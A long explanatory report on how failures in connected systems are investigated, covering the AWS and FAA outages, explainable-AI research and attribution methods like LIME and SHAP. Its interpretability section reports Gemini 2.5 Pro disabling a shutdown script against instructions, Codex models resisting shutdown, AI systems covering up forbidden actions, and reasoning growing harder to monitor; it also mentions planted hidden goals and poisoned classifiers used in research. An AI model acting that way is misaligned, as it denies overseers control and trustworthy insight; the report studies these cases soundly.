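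The record was part of the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up the numerical addresses of machines by name. It held the addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. A program called the Planner regularly produced a new list of addresses, called a plan. AWS ran three copies of another program, the Enactor, to apply the plans, so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

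Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan already in place. That night one Enactor passed this check and then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied the latest one, then began a routine clean-up to delete plans much older than its own. At the same time, the slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, which was now the active one, and this removed all the addresses from the record for DynamoDB. No Enactor could repair the resulting state, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

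As with the vent and the heating, each step made sense on its own. Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and had restored the record by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours. The system that assigns physical servers to customers had lost contact with many of those servers. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this.

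The backlog then delayed the network settings for new servers, which caused automatic health checks to fail on machines that were working. The checks removed those machines from service, restored them when they next passed, and removed them again, which put more load on the checking system. An investigator who arrived at seven in the morning would have seen working machines failing their checks, more than four hours after engineers had corrected the record that started the failures.

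AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an internal account system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the account system responded with invalid answers, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers who wanted to report problems.

The AWS outage stopped Amazon's Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers from working properly for many owners, and some internet-connected beds made by Eight Sleep overheated or stuck in a raised position. Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised publicly and promised a mode that would work during outages. The beds' heaters and motors had not broken, but their controls depended on a cloud service. An owner can learn from AWS why DynamoDB's addresses disappeared, but needs Eight Sleep to explain why a bed without a connection stays hot instead of switching off.

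### The US ground stop of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted nearly all departing flights in the United States for about five hours. The disruption lasted three days and affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

Suspicion fell on artificial intelligence. Three days earlier, the FAA had expanded nationwide a planning system called SMART, which uses AI to predict congestion and suggest routes. *Entire US Airspace Shut Down* (Tangermann, 2026), published on the day of the shutdown, reports that when a journalist raised the timing with Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, he replied, "We're looking at that." The system's maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection, and by the next day senior transport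 officials had too.

SMART was an unlikely cause of the failure because of its position in the system. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) explains that specialists near Washington use it to prepare recommendations, which the FAA's command centre passes to controllers for consideration. A bad recommendation might delay a flight, but it would not interrupt a radar signal. SMART draws on 200 streams of data and could conceivably strain a network, so it was reasonable to ask whether it had contributed, but the only public evidence against it was the date of its expansion.

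Controllers noticed radar and communications signals cutting in and out. *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide* (Funk, 2026) reports that this affected both primary and backup lines at times, across 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the FAA, in its preliminary account, blamed a flood of data from two sites. The trouble was in Nₜ, the network stage. Technicians in El Dorado, Arkansas, had installed new equipment that began making about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised older parts of the network. A device installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also malfunctioned.

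The companies involved still disagree about what was at fault. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre on one line. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made the new device in Arkansas, said the device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail". Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, adds that HPE does not consider the device a router. L3Harris has asked a router manufacturer to change its software, but would not tell Burke which one. HPE said it was not the manufacturer in question, and Cisco, which made the older routers, did not respond.

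FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a broader explanation on 1 December, citing a bad installation, a bad configuration and a design flaw that nobody had noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026) reports that he also described the fibre line as flawed. The next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told Congress that his department needed to watch its contractors more closely, according to Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026).

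These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Two devices can each work as configured and still fail together, because incompatibility is a property of the pair. If all three of Bedford's elements were necessary, each passes the but-for test. The remaining dispute is largely over which company should have foreseen the combination, which more network data alone will not settle.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

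The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however carefully people run it. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people cannot step in. Perrow had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small failures combined in a way that the operators could not understand at the time. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, and he did not claim that they are frequent.

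He also warned that safety devices can add complexity. The AWS outage is an example, because the race condition that emptied the record needed at least two Enactors, and AWS ran several for reliability. Bedford's three elements fit the theory too, although a bad installation is also an ordinary mistake that better supervision might catch.

The main objection is that it is misleading to call accidents inevitable if organisations can run complex, tightly coupled operations for decades with very few serious ones. In research on high-reliability organisations that began in the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley found such records on aircraft carriers, at electricity companies and in the US air traffic control system. They credited constant training, backup staff and equipment, close attention to small errors, and a willingness to let the person nearest a problem make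 the decision.

Perrow's supporters can reply that a theory of rare accidents would predict a long safe record. The weakness of this reply is that a theory that gives no accident rate is hard to refute. The FAA's network doesn't settle the dispute, because his supporters can cite El Dorado while his critics can cite other figures as proof of good management. Bedford said that 3,700 lines had already moved from copper to fibre, and the government said that 68 similar devices had caused no problems.

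The theory is more useful for guiding where investigators look. Checking components one at a time would have found no fault in either of the building's automation rules, and perhaps none in any device in Arkansas. Coupling also affects how much time people have to find the cause. The FAA put slack back into the system by keeping aircraft on the ground while technicians traced the flood. The owner of the office building had no such option on Sunday night, because nobody knew that anything was wrong.

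## What did the explainable AI research programme set out to do, and how has its agenda changed?

In the 1970s, a doctor could ask the computer program MYCIN why it needed a particular fact and get a correct answer. Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford University built MYCIN to diagnose bacterial infections of the blood and recommend antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules people have written with the help of specialists. According to one rule, a Gram-negative, rod-shaped organism that could grow without oxygen was probably *Bacteroides*.

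MYCIN worked backwards from the diagnosis it was trying to establish, and asked the doctor for any fact a rule needed. If the doctor typed WHY, the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that depended on that one. Typing HOW listed the rules behind a conclusion the program had reached. These explanations were faithful because the program displayed the same rules it ran.

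Explanations that replayed a system's rules could still leave a doctor unsatisfied. William Clancey, who built a teaching program on top of MYCIN, gave an example in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). A rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug discolours growing teeth, but the rule did not mention teeth, so replaying it could not reveal the reason for the advice. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) makes the general point that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

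Expert systems lost ground mainly because people could never quite specify the knowledge in the right way, which made the systems "too brittle," as David Gunning told AFCEA, a military communications association. Learned models avoid this problem by taking their patterns from data, but they have no written rules to replay, so the heating network could not respond to a WHY query as MYCIN did.

### DARPA's programme

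In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, briefed possible bidders on a programme to make learned models explainable. Gunning's slides listed questions that users of such models could not answer at the time, including "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" The programme aimed to let users know why a system had erred.

The intended users were people who depend on a system's output, not the engineers who build it. Gunning and Aha give the example of an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue. Investigating failures was also part of the plan from the start. In his AFCEA interview, Gunning imagined an operator who wants to know why an unmanned vehicle back from a mission failed or turned around.

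The work began in May 2017 and was to last four years. Eleven teams built models and ways of presenting explanations, while a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA expected them to follow three strategies:

- *Deep explanation* alters a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or trains a second network to put explanations into words.
- *Interpretable models* have a structure that people can read, such as a list of rules.
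- *Model induction* leaves the original model closed, varies its inputs and fits a simpler model to the responses, as the popular method LIME does.

One team, led by Charles River Analytics, came close to the causal tests an accident investigator would want. It searched a trained model for concepts that a user would recognise, ran experiments that included or removed them, and built a causal model of their effect on the output.

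The evaluation plan was more demanding than most of the research before it. Each team had to give people a task and compare four conditions: a system that explained every decision, the same system with partial explanations, the same system with none, and a leading system that could not produce explanations. Comparing full explanations with none isolates their effect. The fourth condition helps to show whether making a system explainable reduces its performance. The teams were to measure users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. The plan also covered whether users could identify and correct the system's errors, but only as "extra credit".

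Matt Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, summarised the results in a 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He reported studies with 12,700 participants, about 1,900 of them under supervision. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases.

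That last finding is the most encouraging for anyone studying failures, but Turek states it in one line and doesn't say how large the effect was. Recognising that an output is wrong also doesn't identify the fault that caused it. The preference for explanations is even weaker evidence, because people may like an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

Some individual projects did deal with faults. One tool helped people detect "poisoned" image classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a trigger that causes wrong answers. Its users did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. Another technique, Guided Zoom, corrected mistakes by comparing the evidence behind a new classification with the evidence the model had relied on in training. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on images of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on images of aircraft.

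### What counts as a good explanation?

DARPA insisted on experiments with people, and others also complained about how the field judged interpretability. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued that too many researchers called a model interpretable because it looked interpretable to them. They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in cost and in how closely they resemble real use.

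| Level | Who and what it involves | How it might look for the heating network |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Heating engineers try to find faults in the building, with and without the explanations |
| Human-grounded | People doing a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict how the forecast would change if the outdoor reading rose |
| Functionally grounded | No people, only a measurable stand-in for quality | A program counts how many inputs each explanation mentions |

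The levels that require fewer resources are useful only to the extent that their results predict results at the levels that require more. For example, a short explanation scores well if the measure is how few inputs it uses, but it may omit the sensor that failed.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed that explanations are needed when people cannot fully write down what they want from a system, so that a test score leaves something out, as the heating network's accuracy target did. They see little need for an explanation when the goal is complete and well tested.

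The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned from experiments to requirements in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The first two principles are that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, and that the people who receive these explanations should be able to understand them. The third is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, whether or not the output is correct. The fourth is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. In October 2026, Smith's *Explainable AI* still recommended these principles to businesses.

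The principle about knowledge limits would have helped most in the office building. If the system had recognised that 24 °C in empty offices on a freezing evening was unlike anything in its training data, it could have kept the valve open and called an engineer. But NIST's document describes what a good system would do, not how to build one. The principles can also conflict, because an explanation short enough for an office worker will leave out much of what an engineer needs.

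By 2024 the field had many methods, and researchers had many complaints about them. Luca Longo and colleagues collected these complaints in their manifesto, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, which sorts more than two dozen open problems into nine groups. Several groups concern the methods themselves: extending them to newer systems such as language models, making them more robust, and agreeing on what words like "interpretable" mean. Evaluation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim had raised seven years earlier, is still an open problem. Other groups concern how well explanations suit the people who receive them, and the harm explanations can do, such as when someone uses one to manipulate its reader.

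None of the nine headings is about investigating failures. A better method for explaining outputs would help an investigator. But the manifesto is mostly about models and their users, whereas Georgiades's proposal starts from the records of a whole connected system.

### Should anyone explain a black box?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that decisions about matters such as health or imprisonment should come from models that people can read directly, rather than from black boxes, which are models people can't see into because they are too complex or are kept secret.

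Her central argument is that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the black box. If it matched the black box in every case, it would be an equivalent model and nobody would need the original. If a simple explanatory model agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a user looking at one decision can't tell which group that decision belongs to. This is a particular problem for investigators, because failures often occur in unusual cases, where a simplified explanation is least likely to hold.

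Rudin also rejects the usual reason for accepting black boxes, that they are more accurate. DARPA had built its programme around a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha illustrate it with a graph they call "notional", on which deep learning is the most accurate and least explainable technique and decision trees are the reverse. Rudin reproduces the graph as a fictional depiction. She says readable models often do just as well on tables of meaningful measurements. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years, using three short rules about age, sex and previous offences. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. Somebody can easily mistype one of those, and the defendant may never find out, whereas a wrong entry is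 easy to spot when there are only three rules.

The standard example of the danger comes from a 1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. Researchers used hospital records, not X-rays, to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. But a third model, which produced readable rules from the same data, learned the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying.

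The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment improved their chances of survival. Sending them home because a model rated them low-risk would have deprived them of that treatment. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

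Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on these records. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a constant. Each fᵢ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a chosen pair of inputs. A doctor can plot every term, see how much it adds to the predicted risk, and remove or correct it. The heating formula in which a high reading and the weekend together cut the forecast by an extra 60 kW is also a sum of single and paired terms, so a plot would have revealed that interaction. The readable pneumonia model scored an AUC of about 0.86, slightly better than a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Readability had cost nothing.

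People could see from the model that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but they needed to know how hospitals treat asthma to work out why. They also had to notice that the term looked wrong, and they might have missed an equally misleading term that agreed with medical expectations.

The main reply to Rudin is that for many tasks nobody has a readable model that works as well as a black box. If a black box detects tumours that no readable model can find, refusing to use it also harms patients. The pneumonia records had a few dozen inputs, each with a medical meaning. A single pixel or word has little meaning by itself, and large neural networks do best with images, speech and text. For images, Rudin proposes networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples. No comparable solution exists yet for large language models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,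 Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) see some progress on models that are readable by design, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most advanced systems.

Both positions can be right about different parts of the same connected system. Rudin's argument is strongest for problems like a heating forecast based on a handful of temperatures, where the supplier should have to show that its network beats a readable model before installing it. The argument is weaker for a self-driving car's camera. Even for the heating forecast, a readable model would not have revealed that the building's sensor had drifted.

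### Two laboratories change direction

Some researchers set out to make black-box systems readable after training when no readable system could replace them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a neural network, as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a finished program. If it succeeded completely, engineers could again ask WHY and get an answer based on how the network works.

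Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that their team had given up full reverse-engineering as its main goal. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, such as long tasks in which a model uses tools. The obstacles they list include superposition and self-repair. In self-repair, other parts of a network may compensate when researchers disable one part, so the experiment does not reveal what the disabled part did. The two drifted sensors in the office building cause the same problem, because if one is corrected, the other still closes the valve.

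The team's experience with sparse autoencoders helped change its mind. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features that researchers hope people can recognise. The team spent much of 2024 improving these tools, judging them largely by how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals. Nanda and colleagues now consider this a mistake, because nobody knew what a smaller error meant for understanding the model. They also tested the prediction that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found it largely false. They still find sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

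The team now judges research by "proxy tasks", which stand in for a larger goal and have a checkable result. In one such task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. The hidden goal is a planted fault, so success is easy to recognise. The team also recommends trying the simplest method first.

Their own example is an investigation of why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being switched off. The model was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote out before acting, and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They then changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, and the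 model complied every time. This but-for test, changing the suspected cause and checking the outcome, required no knowledge of the model's internals. The explanation may not extend to other models. Palisade Research, a group that studies such behaviour, found that some of the Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team announced its own turn towards earlier safety benefits, with more emphasis on immediate need. Lindsey gives this work a horizon of eighteen months or less. One reason for the change is that AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, which makes "forensic investigation, root-cause analysis, and legible public communication" more important. Such an investigation often depends on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation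 drove the decision.

Lindsey's other main reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which casts doubt on the method that worked for Gemini. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An investigator who relies on written reasoning may therefore learn less from it. This makes Anthropic's team more interested in tools that inspect activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which translates activations into text.

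The two teams also differ over how closely research should be tied to measurable tasks. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey values such tasks as a final check but is wary of using them to guide the work. His team prefers to explore a puzzling behaviour freely until they understand it.

### The case for full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and together they can mislead. A proper debugger, which lets the programmer look inside the running program, may reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects understanding to last longer than a quick fix, because engineers who know why a fix works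 have some idea of when it will stop working. This matters if future systems are very different from current ones.

Gao disputes the claim that progress towards full understanding can't be measured. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour in a small language model by identifying the circuit, or set of connected components, that produces it. That circuit had more than two dozen large components. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller ones. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the team trained new models designed to be simple inside, while the earlier researchers studied an existing model. Gao also admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. He takes this to mean that there is plenty of room to improve, but a sceptic could equally conclude that the goal is out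 of reach.

One sceptical reader of Gao's post argued that a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that even a complete answer to one narrow question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. The reader asked how Gao's programme would differ from the pragmatic one if he settled for a well-supported answer instead. This objection carries some weight for failure investigation, because an engineer deciding whether to replace a sensor or retrain a model needs enough evidence to choose, but often doesn't need a full account of the network.

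A critic of DeepMind's post worried that researchers who work only on problems with a foreseeable payoff may miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues concede this might be true and want part of the field to continue with the ambitious approach. Their claim is about where the next researcher would do the most good, and they think curiosity already attracts more people to basic science than its value justifies.

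Some newer evidence favours the ambitious side. The pseudonymous blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes work by the company Goodfire suggesting that the individual units of language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Removing the weakest 92% of unit activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, and most units appeared to have a single identifiable role. If this holds more widely, units with several unrelated meanings are a less severe problem than the theory of superposition led many to expect. It is unknown whether it holds for the leading companies' models, because their designs are secret.

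## How do the standard methods explain a single output?

Engineers usually explain a single output by applying a general-purpose method that compares it with the model's outputs for other inputs. They rarely try to reverse-engineer the network. Most of these methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Most are also post-hoc, meaning they explain a finished model that wasn't built to be readable.

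Suppose the office building's hot-water pump has two sensors on its bearing, one for temperature and one for vibration. A trained model turns their readings into a score between 0 and 1, and an alarm sounds if the score is above 0.5.

| | Normal vibration | High vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature | 0 | 0.1 |
| High temperature | 0.2 | 0.9 |

One morning both readings are high, the score is 0.9 and the alarm sounds. Write T = 1 if the temperature reading is high and 0 if it is normal, and V likewise for vibration. The four scores then fit the formula

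f(T, V) = 0.2T + 0.1V + 0.6TV.

As with the heating forecast, most of the score comes from the combination of the two readings, and each attribution method divides that share between them by its own rule.

### LIME fits a simple formula around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs no access to the inside of the model, and it works in four steps:

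1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise and that can be present or absent, such as the words of a message or patches of an image.
2. Make many variations of the input by removing parts at random, and run the model on each.
3. Give each variation a weight, which is smaller the less it resembles the original.
4. Fit a short linear formula to the model's outputs, paying most attention to the variations with large weights. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation.

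In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

In the formula, x is the original input, f(z) is the model's output for a variation z, and g(z′) is the formula's estimate of f(z) based on z′, the list of parts that are present. D measures how far the variation is from the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits the number of terms.

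The pump has only four possible variations. If σ is such that each reading reset to normal halves a variation's weight, the best fit is about

g = −0.27 + 0.6T + 0.5V.

LIME would therefore give temperature 0.6 and vibration 0.5. The formula is only an approximation. It predicts 0.83 for the actual alarm, which the model scored at 0.9, and a score below zero for a healthy pump. The coefficients also depend on the neighbourhood width σ. They fall to 0.5 and 0.4 if all four variations count equally, and approach 0.8 and 0.7 as the neighbourhood narrows. *Next-Gen Explainable AI (XAI) for Federated and Distributed Internet of Things Systems* (Karras, Giannaros and colleagues, 2026), a review in *Future Internet*, points out that nobody has a principled way to choose this width.

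LIME also can't find a reason that can't be described in terms of the parts of the input it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Removing patches won't reveal this rule, because the colour runs through the whole picture. They suggest measuring how well the fitted formula reproduces the model's outputs and showing the result to users, so they can tell when an explanation is poor.

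When the parts do suit the problem, an explanation can show what a model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out data. One explanation gave high scores to "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a shortcut, as the X-ray models did when they recognised the hospital.

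### Shapley values average over every order

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a team. Applied to a model, the rule starts with both readings normal and switches them to their actual values one at a time, crediting each with the change in the score. The credit depends on which reading is switched first, so the rule averages it over all orders.

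| Order | Temperature's share | Vibration's share |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Vibration first | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| Average | **0.5** | **0.4** |

For any number of inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where F is the set of all inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the output when i joins the inputs in S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. Applied to the heating forecast, where a high reading and the weekend together removed 80 kW, the rule assigns 40 kW to each.

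Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this rule. They considered all explanations made of a constant plus a score for each input, which include LIME's, and proved that only Shapley values have all three of these properties. First, the constant and the scores add up exactly to the model's output, unlike LIME's 0.83. Second, an absent input scores zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

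Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP averages the model's predictions over a set of background data that the user supplies. It starts from the average prediction when no inputs are known, called the base value, and works out how that average changes as each input becomes known.

An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, but 50 sensors have more than a million billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it quickly in general. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore tries only a sample of combinations. Like LIME, it fits a linear formula to the results, but it weights the combinations so that the formula's coefficients approximate Shapley values.

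To reduce computation further, Kernel SHAP often treats the inputs as independent of one another. But a failing bearing usually heats up and vibrates at the same time. Kernel SHAP may still run the model on readings that describe a very hot but perfectly steady bearing. The training data may never have included that combination, so the model's output for it may be unreliable.

### One alarm, two correct attributions

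The split of 0.5 and 0.4 comes from comparing the alarm with a baseline, in this case a pump that is cool and steady. If the pump is old and has vibrated strongly for years, the engineer may prefer to use an ordinary day as the baseline, when the temperature is normal, the vibration is high and the score is 0.1. Only the temperature has changed, so it receives the whole increase in the score, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and vibration receives nothing.

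Both attributions are correct because the first explains why the score is 0.9 instead of 0, and the second explains why it is 0.9 instead of 0.1. Vibration can't account for the second difference because it is the same in both cases. People reason the same way when they blame a fire on a dropped match and not on the oxygen in the room.

SHAP's background data can also mix the two baselines. If temperature was normal in every background record and vibration was high in half of them, the base value is 0.05, and SHAP attributes 0.65 to temperature and 0.2 to vibration. A SHAP chart is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states which background data was used.

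### A high score does not mean a false reading

Now suppose the vibration sensor was stuck on "high" and the bearing was steady. Against the cool, steady baseline, vibration still scores 0.4. This describes the model accurately, because the reading did raise the model's output. But a bearing that was really shaking would have produced the same 0.4, since the model would have received the same number. To find out whether the reading was false, somebody has to check it against something else, such as a handheld meter.

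The choice of baseline can hide the faulty sensor. If the sensor got stuck two months ago and the engineer uses last month's records as background data, every record shows high vibration, and the sensor gets an attribution of zero. The false reading still passes the but-for test, because a correct reading would have kept the model's score at 0.2 and the alarm would not have sounded.

Shapley values also don't show how faults combine. In the earlier example, either of the two drifted temperature sensors was enough to close the heating valve, and each has a Shapley value of one half. If the valve had closed only when both sensors read falsely high, each value would still have been one half. An engineer needs to distinguish these cases, because repairing one sensor would have prevented the failure only in the second.

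### Gradients and integrated gradients

Engineers who can see inside a neural network can use a faster method, which is to calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each input. The gradient measures how steeply the output rises as that input increases slightly. The software that trains networks already calculates gradients of this kind. A saliency map displays them as a picture, with the brightest colours on the pixels that affect the output most.

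If the pump's readings can take any value from 0 (normal) to 1 (high), the gradients at the moment of the alarm are 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for temperature and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for vibration. They add up to 1.5, which is more than the whole score, because a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a reading, not how much that reading contributed to it.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a worse problem, in which the gradient is zero even though the input affected the output. Suppose an output rises with its only input until both reach 1, then stays flat. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the input seems not to matter. A broken sensor that reports an extreme value could push a model into such a flat region.

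Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. For the pump, the baseline is a cool and steady bearing. Along the line, the temperature gradient is 0.2 + 0.6α, which averages 0.5, and the vibration gradient is 0.1 + 0.6α, which averages 0.4. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, which is 0.9 here.

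These happen to match the Shapley values, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs have a baseline of 0, and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one at every point on the line between the baseline and the actual values. Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

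Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable rules. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four new versions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. These proofs show that the method follows from the rules, but not that the rules are the right ones for finding a fault.

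*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) says that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral to within 5% of its exact value. The same paper describes the choice of baseline as an open question. The usual baseline for images is a completely black picture, but then any black pixel in the actual image scores zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if its blackness decided the outcome. A baseline of zero for every input would be no better for the heating network, because an outdoor temperature of 0 °C is freezing, not neutral.

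### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. It doesn't have to divide the credit for a combined effect. Karras and colleagues write the search for one as minimising

d(x, x\*) + λ₁ L_pred(f(x\*), y_target) + λ₂ L_plaus(x\*).

The first term is the distance between the actual input x and the altered input x\*. The second penalises an alteration that fails to produce the desired output, and the third penalises one that doesn't resemble realistic data. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties.

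For the pump, the desired output is a score of 0.5 or less. Lowering the temperature reading from 1 to 0.5 or the vibration reading from 1 to about 0.43 would achieve this. The temperature change is slightly smaller, so the explanation would be that the alarm would not have gone off if the temperature had been only half as far above normal. But this result depends on how somebody chose to compare degrees with vibration when defining the distance. A technician who can rebalance the pump but cannot cool it would find the vibration explanation more useful.

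One solution is to offer several counterfactuals. Karras and colleagues add a term that rewards differences among them. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) instead uses Shapley values to find which inputs count for or against a classification.

Of the standard methods, this method comes closest to the but-for test, but it tests the model's input rather than the physical cause of that input. Wrapping the temperature sensor in a damp cloth would lower the reading as the explanation requires and stop the alarm, while the bearing kept overheating. If a vibration sensor is stuck, the explanation correctly shows that a lower reading would have prevented the alarm, but not that the reading should have been lower.

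### Models that name concepts first

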